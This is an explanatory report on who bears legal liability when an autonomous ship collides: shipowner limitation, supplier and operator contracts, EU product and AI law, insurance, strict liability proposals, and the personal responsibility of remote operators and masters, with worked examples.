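A shipowner can usually limit what it pays after a major accident to an amount based on the ship's size. Under older British law, an owner lost this right unless it could prove that the accident happened without its "actual fault or privity", meaning that the people who ran the company were not personally to blame.

The Lady Gwendolen carried stout from Dublin to Liverpool for its owner, the brewer Guinness. In November 1961 the master took the ship into the Mersey in dense fog at close to full speed. He only glanced at the radar now and then, and the ship struck the Freshfield, which was at anchor. Guinness accepted liability but asked to limit it.

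In 1965 the Court of Appeal refused to let Guinness limit its liability for a collision in fog involving one of its ships. The master had regularly gone too fast in fog, and anyone who examined the ship's logs could have discovered this. Nobody in management had examined them or impressed on him the official warnings about relying on radar. The director responsible for the ships knew little about shipping, but the court held Guinness to the standard of an ordinary reasonable shipowner, even though its main business was beer. The director's failure to make sure that someone supervised the use of radar was the company's own fault.

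The case is a close parallel to AI navigation because radar was then a fairly new aid, and the master trusted it without using it properly. Under that test, the example company would probably lose its right to limit its liability if its directors had ignored months of logs showing that operators no longer looked at the cameras.

Today the test is much harder for claimants to meet in countries that apply the 1976 limitation convention. They must prove that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, committed with intent to cause such loss or "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result". Careless supervision of the kind in The Lady Gwendolen is not enough. In The Leerort (2001), the Court of Appeal suggested that the owner must have foreseen the very loss that occurred. In 2016 an English court refused to let the owner of the Atlantik Confidence limit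 its liability for the ship's sinking, but only after finding that the owner had arranged for the crew to sink it.

The example company would lose its liability limit only if someone senior enough to count as the company itself knew that a collision was probable and accepted the risk. Suppose a managing director had read about three night-time takeovers involving small boats and still refused to restrict the software. That would be strong evidence of poor management, but the company would probably keep its limit, because the director could say that an operator had prevented all three accidents and that nobody had mentioned tows.

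Under the current amounts, a ship of 4,000 gross tonnage has a limit for property claims of

1,510,000 + 604 × (4,000 − 2,000) = 2,718,000 SDR

The convention first offsets the two collision claims and then limits the balance. If the example ship is that size, the company pays about 2.7 million of the 4.4 million it owes, and the tug's owner loses the other 1.7 million. Cargo owners whose claims succeed have to share the same fund. Claims for death and injury have a separate, higher limit.

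### Recovering money from the supplier or the remote operations firm

The company will want others to share this cost, but its contract with the remote operations firm may not help much. Carey describes AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard management agreement for autonomous ships from the shipping association BIMCO. The agreement generally caps the manager's liability for an incident at ten times the annual fee. It also excludes liability for negligence by the crew, which includes remote operators, unless the manager failed in its own duties concerning the crew or the centre. If the operator simply missed the towing lights, the company would recover nothing from the firm. If the firm had supplied an untrained operator and its annual fee was 200,000, the company could recover up to 2 million.

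The claim against the software supplier depends mainly on the purchase contract, which may limit damages to the price of the system. The tug's owner has no such contract but could sue the supplier for negligence to recover the 1.7 million still unpaid. As the Comité Maritime International points out, the 1910 Convention does not prevent such claims, and suppliers cannot limit their liability under the 1976 convention. Few people bring these claims, perhaps because they are hard to prove. The programmer may have made the mistake years earlier, and in some countries the deadline for suing may have passed.

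The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets only some victims claim compensation without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduced in a later update. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect exists if the victim shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can usually still argue that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

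The Directive compensates individuals and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

| Loss in the accident | Can the victim use the Directive against the supplier? |
|---|---|
| A deckhand on the tug breaks an arm | Yes |
| The drifting barge damages a family's yacht before it sinks | Yes |
| A fisherman's boat, used only for work, is damaged | No |
| The tug, the barge and the container ship | No |
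| Commercial cargo | No |

Most of the financial loss from a shipping accident therefore falls outside it. The company would still need a good contract, and the tug's owner would still have to prove negligence.

The EU's AI Act gives them little help either. Marine equipment already has its own safety legislation, so the Act's detailed duties for high-risk AI do not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it sets technical and testing standards under the Marine Equipment Directive. The Act does not create a right to compensation, and the Commission withdrew a proposed separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

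### What insurers require

The company's hull insurance pays for damage to the ship and, on traditional English terms, three quarters of its liability for a collision. A protection and indemnity (P&I) club, an insurer owned by its shipowner members, covers most other claims, including cargo and injury claims. Both normally require the ship to keep its classification and government certificates. A ship that exceeds the limits in its MASS certificate could therefore have problems with its insurance as well as its flag administration. Hill Dickinson adds that insurers may ask for proof of satisfactory cyber defences.

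Under English law, the company must give the insurer a fair picture of the risk before the policy begins. It should disclose that the ship navigates autonomously, how many ships each operator supervises and whether people have had to take over unexpectedly. If it leaves something out by mistake and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer can reduce its payment in proportion. For example, if the company paid a premium of 200,000 but the insurer would have charged 250,000 had it known all the facts, the company receives 80% of its claim. If the company concealed something deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy and pay nothing.

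An insurer may also write its own conditions into the policy, such as a ban on autonomous navigation at night in fishing grounds. *Seaworthiness and Autonomous Ships* (2021) explains that breaking such a promise, called a warranty, now suspends the cover instead of ending the policy. A company that breaks the ban for one night is uninsured that night but covered again after the ship leaves the area. Under a fixed-period policy, an insurer also need not pay for a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the company knowingly sent the ship to sea in that condition. A managing director who reads a report about a dangerous fault and lets the ship sail anyway therefore risks the company's insurance, even if that conduct is not serious enough to threaten its right to limit liability.

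### Proposals for strict liability

Under strict liability, the company would pay for damage its autonomous ship caused even if nobody had been careless. Shipping already has such rules for oil pollution, wreck removal and passengers' deaths and injuries. If the example ship's fuel tanks had leaked, the people affected by the oil would not have had to prove fault.

Supporters of extending strict liability to collisions argue that victims should be no worse off because the other ship was autonomous. Victims may be unable to find the error among the work of hundreds of developers. The company chose the technology, benefits from it and can do most to prevent accidents by choosing where to use it. Opponents usually reply that some owners may adopt the technology because they cannot find crews, and that strict liability would punish investment in systems that could prove safer. These are weak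 reasons to leave the other ship's owner uncompensated, since the company can insure against the risk and include the premium in its freight rates.

Fairness between ships is a more serious problem. If an autonomous ship holds its course correctly and a conventional ship turns into it, the autonomous ship should not be liable merely because software was steering. An exception for the other ship's negligence would solve that case, but not one where two ships behave identically and nobody is careless, because only the autonomous ship would be liable. The Comité Maritime International also warns that companies might hide that the software was in control.

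It is hard to say which ships a strict liability rule should cover. A ship may navigate autonomously for six hours and under a human officer for the next two, so the liability that applies could change several times in one voyage. Applying the rule to every ship fitted with the technology would be simpler but would also cover accidents in which a person was steering. Applying it to technical failures on all ships would require courts to separate technical errors from human ones, which is often impossible when an operator relied on a misleading display.

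A strict rule for collisions would also conflict with the 1910 Convention, so governments would have to amend it. The specialists who examined the Convention preferred an additional protocol to a new treaty if amendments prove necessary. IMO is not close to starting this work. Its Legal Committee adopted a revised road map for autonomous ships in April 2026, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, which manages Liberia's ship registry. But the committee declined to set up a working group at its next session, which it considered premature while the MASS Code was unfinished. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code a month later, so that reason no longer applies.

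In the meantime, courts could treat a defective autonomous ship as a vessel at fault. The tug's owner would have to show that the ship behaved less safely than other mariners were entitled to expect, but would not have to identify a careless programmer. Courts could then treat two ships the same if they behaved the same, whether a person or software was steering. This approach would need no new treaty. However, courts that insist on human negligence might reject it, so the tug's owner could win in one country and lose in another.

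## When the master or remote operator is held personally responsible

The company usually pays for a collision, because it has the insurance and the other vessel's owner would rather sue a firm than an employee. But the master and the remote operator, unlike the company, can lose a navigator's certificate or go to prison. Most of the laws that apply to them were written for people aboard the ship.

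One objective of IMO's MASS Code is to "address responsibility for the operation and human oversight" of autonomous ships. The Code requires one human master at any given time, but it creates no offences or penalties. The legal consequences for the master after an accident depend on national law.

### Certificates, prosecutions and claims

In Britain, the same mistake can have several consequences, each with its own test.

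| Consequence | What the authorities or claimant must show | Difficulty when the person is ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of certificate | The officer is unfit or was seriously negligent | A remote operator may not hold a ship officer's certificate |
| Prosecution for endangering ships | A deliberate act or neglect of duty | The offence covers people on or near their ship |
| Prosecution for breaking the collision regulations | The person was responsible for the ship's conduct when it broke the rules | The person may only have been supervising |
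| Prosecution for manslaughter | Gross negligence caused a death | Few cases show what a careful remote operator does |
| Civil claim | Carelessness caused the loss | The operator may work for another firm |

The offence of endangering ships, in section 58 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, applies only to a master or seaman who is on board the ship or in its immediate vicinity, so it does not cover a master 200 miles away. The regulations that bring COLREG into British law are broader. They cover the owner, the master and anyone responsible at the time for the conduct of the vessel, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. A person who took all reasonable precautions has a defence.

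An operator who steers from a desk is clearly responsible for the ship's conduct, but it is less clear whether an operator who watches the software steer is also responsible. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, faced the same question about cars. It tentatively defined a driver to include someone who monitors the road in order to steer or brake when necessary, but not someone who only advises an automated system. *Remote driving* (2023), the Commission's paper, reports that a narrow majority of respondents agreed. By analogy, the example ship's operator would count as conducting it for the whole watch, while an engineer who only monitored the machinery would not.

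If the tug's owner did sue the operator personally, the 1976 limitation convention would cap the operator's liability at 2.7 million SDR, because it also protects people whose mistakes the shipowner is responsible for. That is still far more than an operator could pay, so the employment contract should require the employer to cover such claims.

### Responsible "at all times"

On a conventional ship, the master remains responsible while asleep. If a collision happens on another officer's watch, a fair inquiry looks at whether the master wrote standing orders that made clear when to call, left the watch to an officer fit to keep it, and came when called. The same approach would work ashore, where the master may be at another desk when the remote operator makes a mistake.

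A master ashore knows the ship's position and planned route as well as a master aboard does, but other facts may never reach the shore centre. For example, the master cannot see the salt on the thermal camera's window, and may know of a change to the tracker only by the description "improved clutter filtering". The master can slow the ship or order an operator to take over, but only if the link and the override work.

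The Code addresses some of this. A master who never received the alert could cite its provisions on alerts and the means to intervene. A remote operator could cite the provision against assigning operators tasks they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre. Under the Code, accountability should also be traceable to the firms that develop, deploy or operate software. But that provision concerns organisations and does not set out how a disciplinary panel should divide blame between a master and a programmer.

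Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between requiring human oversight and defining "autonomous" systems as ones that act without human intervention. She was analysing a draft, but the adopted text keeps both the requirement and the definition. The two are compatible if a person supervises the system's decisions without making each one. The master is then responsible for decisions made by someone else's software, so it matters whether "responsible" means being in command or being to blame.

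### Who counts as master or crew

Under the Merchant Shipping Act, a master is anyone, except a pilot, who has command or charge of a ship, which can include someone ashore. A seaman is someone who works on board, so a remote operator who is not the master does not count as a seaman. According to West P&I's *Maritime Autonomy Policy*, a government-backed review of the Act found no provision for remote operators or the centres they work in.

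The British government consulted on new legislation in 2021 and published its response in the Department for Transport's *Future of Transport Regulatory Review* (2023). Of the 46 people and organisations who answered the question, 35 agreed that remote operators should not count as seafarers. Those who disagreed were mainly worried about employment rights and safe working conditions. The government thought that operators would not be seafarers, but that it should have powers to regulate their training, watchkeeping hours and working conditions.

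Opinion on the master was more divided. Of 50 respondents, 23 wanted to modify the master's responsibilities for these ships, 19 did not and eight did not know. The response describes the 23 as a majority, although they were less than half. The sample is also a poor guide to the industry, since it included 13 marine engineering and technology companies but only one shipping company.

In September 2023 the Department for Transport promised to update the law "when parliamentary time allows". A minister repeated the promise in the same words in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026 (Mather, 2026, *Unmanned Marine Systems*).

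The Maritime and Coastguard Agency is reviewing all merchant shipping legislation to decide how far a remote operator may "properly assume responsibility" under it. The agency's *Consultation Document* (2026), on draft navigation safety regulations, lists reporting, routeing, ice patrols, weather reports and danger messages as duties that might partly fall on the operator. In the accompanying *Response form*, the agency asks which requirements a remote operator should be able to fulfil, and to what extent.

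Suppose the example ship loses a container overboard and nobody sends the danger message. Under the present rules, the obvious person to blame is the master, even if the remote operator saw the container fall and did not mention it. The draft regulations would make the company liable too for some duties, including danger messages, and would allow exemptions where an autonomous ship's inherent characteristics make compliance impossible. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. The agency aims to publish an overview of the responses within three months and to bring the regulations into force during 2027, so the operator's position is still undecided in October 2026.

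Canada's policy for small crewless vessels, in effect since February 2022, places the initial duty on the organisation. The vessel's authorised representative, usually its owner, must prepare a risk assessment and apply to a review board before operating. PortNews' *IMO MASS Code takes effect* (2026) gives the limits as 12 metres in length or 15 gross tonnage, so the policy would not cover the example ship. It also concerns permission to operate and does not specify who should be punished after an accident. Still, it makes one identifiable party responsible for the decision to sail without a crew, which British law does less clearly.

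### An operator in another country

A remote operator may never enter the country where the accident happens. The example ship could fly the Norwegian flag and hit a fishing boat near Denmark while a Polish citizen with a Polish certificate supervises it from a centre in Britain.

Under Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), only the flag state or the person's own state may prosecute or discipline the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship" over a collision on the high seas. Only the state that issued a certificate may withdraw it. The same rules apply in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, which begins where its territorial sea ends, at most 12 nautical miles from the coastal baseline.

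| State | Connection | Collision 40 miles off Denmark | Collision 5 miles off Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Flag | May prosecute | May prosecute if its law applies |
| Poland | Nationality and certificate | May prosecute and withdraw the certificate | May prosecute if its law applies, and withdraw the certificate |
| Britain | Location of the centre | Apparently may not prosecute | May prosecute if its law applies |
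| Denmark | Nearest coast | May not prosecute | May prosecute, but needs Britain to hand over the operator |

Article 97 seems to rule out a British prosecution for the collision farther out, even though the operator made the mistake in Britain, where police could quickly reach them. A British court might decide that the article protects only people aboard, since its drafters did not have remote operators in mind. But the words "in the service of the ship" fit a remote operator well. Governments could settle the point by agreement before a case arises.

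Requiring the centre to be in the flag state would remove part of the problem. Two-thirds of those who answered the Department for Transport thought this unnecessary, though many acknowledged that a centre elsewhere could cause jurisdictional difficulties. The government said it was still exploring the issue. Most respondents to the Law Commission wanted to ban driving cars remotely from abroad, partly because it would be hard to hold the drivers accountable. A similar ban would suit shipping badly, because a ship sailing from Norway to Denmark would need a different centre on each side, and the change of command at the boundary would add a risk.

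A more practical condition of approval would require the company to keep a representative in the flag state, identify the operator on watch and produce that person for an inquiry. This would not force anyone to stand trial, but investigators would at least know whom to question.

### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure in a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over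 the design of the systems.

A remote operator can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure that the system's design helped cause. The control centre records each command to the second, so an investigator can see exactly what the operator failed to do. The only record of the decision to filter out weak radar echoes may be a line in the release notes. It is also easier to blame one operator than the dozens of engineers who may have worked on the tracker.

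A road accident partly supports the argument. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. US investigators criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of its drivers. They also found that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. She had some real control, so she was more than a scapegoat, but she was the only one the criminal courts punished.

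The idea of meaningful human control offers a way to decide when blame is fair. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, argue that people should be held responsible only if they had control and knew both the system and their own role in it. They warn against "nominal" responsibility, which a law or a manufacturer assigns to someone who cannot reasonably carry it out.

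The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone. A ship that steers across a towline fails this condition even if every component works. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system has to understand what it can do and accept that they may have to answer for what it does. That person does not have to be the one steering, and could be a designer or someone at a control centre.

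Dynamic positioning holds a ship in place automatically, and operators described the job as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Calvert and colleagues find that the tracing condition was poorly met in some dynamic positioning accidents. Those accidents involved poor training, poor alarms and a weak understanding of how the whole system worked.

Under this approach, whether the master or remote operator of the example ship is personally responsible depends on what they knew or should have known, how much time they had, and whether they had the means to act. A court could use the same facts to judge negligence, so it would not need a new legal theory.

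### The case for one responsible master

The programmer did not know about the tug and the operator did not know how the tracker worked, so if blame required complete knowledge of the system, perhaps nobody could be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In practice, Ramidi writes, the master, the remote operator, the ship manager and several suppliers may all influence the outcome, and unless authority is clear beforehand, the investigation risks becoming a contest over "system boundaries and contractual wording".

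Having one responsible master prevents that contest while the ship is at sea, because everyone knows whose order to follow. Being responsible also gives the master a strong reason to resist commercial pressure. A master who could always blame the software would find it harder to insist on slowing down.

This is a good argument for giving one person command, but it does not justify punishing that person whenever something goes wrong. "Responsible at all times" makes sense if it means that the master must explain every accident. Treating the master as guilty of every accident would make them a guarantor of software they did not choose and cannot inspect.

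### Two failed takeovers

The head-on encounter from the earlier time budget tests these arguments. In both versions below, the example ship collides with the other vessel and a member of the other crew dies. If the alert takes 10 seconds to reach the shore and the ship takes 120 seconds to turn, the operator has the following time left to notice, understand and decide.

| | Alert at 3 miles | Alert at 2 miles |
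|---|---|---|
| Time the operator had | 270 seconds | 137 seconds |
| Time the budget assumes the operator needs | 170 seconds | 170 seconds |
| Difference | 100 seconds to spare | 33 seconds too late |
| What the operator did | Ignored the alert | Responded at the assumed pace |

In the first version, the operator had completed the training, had no other ship in difficulty and saw the alert, but kept reading messages on a phone. The operator had the knowledge, time and means to act, so the crumple-zone objection is weak. An inquiry could fairly take away the operator's certificate. Whether this was gross negligence would depend on how obvious the danger was.

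The same log can have a less damning explanation. If the centre received 40 alerts in an eight-hour watch, one every 12 minutes, and 39 were false, the company had taught the operator to ignore them. The operator may also have responded to the alert, but too slowly. Someone who needed 340 seconds, twice the assumed time, would have started the turn 70 seconds too late. Investigators should therefore establish what the operator was doing before they say the operator ignored an alert.

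The operator alone is responsible if the master had told operators to take every traffic alert seriously and had no reason to doubt this operator. The master shares responsibility if he or she knew that the operator used a phone on watch and did nothing to stop it.

In the second version, the operator did what the training required and the ship still could not avoid the collision. Punishing the operator would make them the crumple zone. The standard is a reasonably careful operator, and the company's own plan allowed 170 seconds to react. That answers a prosecutor who argues that someone who reacted in 137 seconds would have saved the ship, even if the fastest colleague reacted that quickly in the simulator.

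The operator could still be at fault for what they did, or failed to do, before the alert. An operator who had silenced an earlier warning, or had watched the other ship approach for ten minutes without acting, had more time than the table shows. The master could also be at fault if, say, three exercises had shown that alerts at 2 miles came too late, and the master had read the results but let the ship continue at full speed. That master would have known about the danger and had the time and authority to reduce it. Without such facts, the master should explain the accident and keep the certificate, and the inquiry should turn to whoever set the alert at 2 miles.

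### What road law does differently

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem by giving the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", immunity from prosecution for offences that arise from the way an authorised car drives itself. A company must answer for how the car behaves. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity lasts through a transition period, which must be long enough to prepare for driving. A user who has done nothing by the end of it becomes responsible again. The government has planned for the full scheme to take effect in the second half of 2027.

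Britain has no equivalent rule for ships, and copying this one unchanged would not work. Suppose a remote operator had immunity for three minutes after each alert, long enough for every step in the time budget before the turn. In the first version, the immunity would end 220 seconds before the collision, leaving enough time for the ship to turn. In the second, it would end 87 seconds before the collision, but turning takes 120, so the operator would become responsible when it was already too late to avoid the collision. A maritime rule would have to restore responsibility only while the ship can still avoid the danger.

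The Act's immunity is for someone inside the car. The Law Commission consulted on two narrower protections for remote drivers. One was immunity for problems outside the driver's knowledge and control, such as a badly secured load, which 16 of 23 respondents supported. The other was a defence for a driver who could not have avoided the offence even by driving competently and carefully, which 16 of 21 supported. The respondents chose to take part, and their views have no legal force.

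The second protection would suit the case of the late alert well. The law firm DAC Beachcroft opposed both protections, arguing that immunity would remove a control over safety and that remote drivers should meet the same standard as drivers in the car. Another firm, Clyde & Co, would allow the defence only if there was evidence that the remote driving system had failed. For ships, failure should include an alert that came too late because of the system's design, even if every component worked.

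The first protection would have limits at sea too. An operator cannot see salt on a camera window, but an operator who notices that a passing ship is missing from the thermal image has a reason to investigate. Some respondents made the same point about cars, where sensors may tell a remote driver about an unfastened seat belt.

### Fair treatment after an accident

Seafarers' unions have long complained that governments treat crews as criminals after accidents. In December 2007 a drifting crane barge struck the anchored tanker Hebei Spirit off South Korea, causing a large oil spill. The authorities kept the master and chief officer in the country for about 18 months, and the ITF, the international union federation, was among those who campaigned for their release.

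The unions want states to follow the guidelines on fair treatment that IMO and the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006. These call for prompt investigations, interpreters, independent legal advice and protection against self-incrimination. Under the guidelines, states should hold seafarers no longer than necessary, and shipowners should keep paying them. In 2025 the two organisations added guidelines for seafarers detained on suspicion of crimes. Neither set is binding, so a government under public pressure can ignore both.

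The 2006 guidelines define a seafarer as someone who works on board, which excludes remote operators. Some of the protections matter less ashore, because an operator who lives near the centre is unlikely to be stranded in a foreign port. Legal advice and protection against self-incrimination matter at least as much as they do on board, because the operator's manager may be in the room minutes after a collision, asking for a written statement that the company could later use to blame the operator.

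The company can offer the same protections by contract. It could pay for a lawyer who does not represent the company, keep paying the operator during the inquiry and let the operator see the full recording before giving a statement. The recording should include what the screens showed and when each alert arrived, because the operator's commands alone would not show whether the operator had 270 seconds or 137 to respond.
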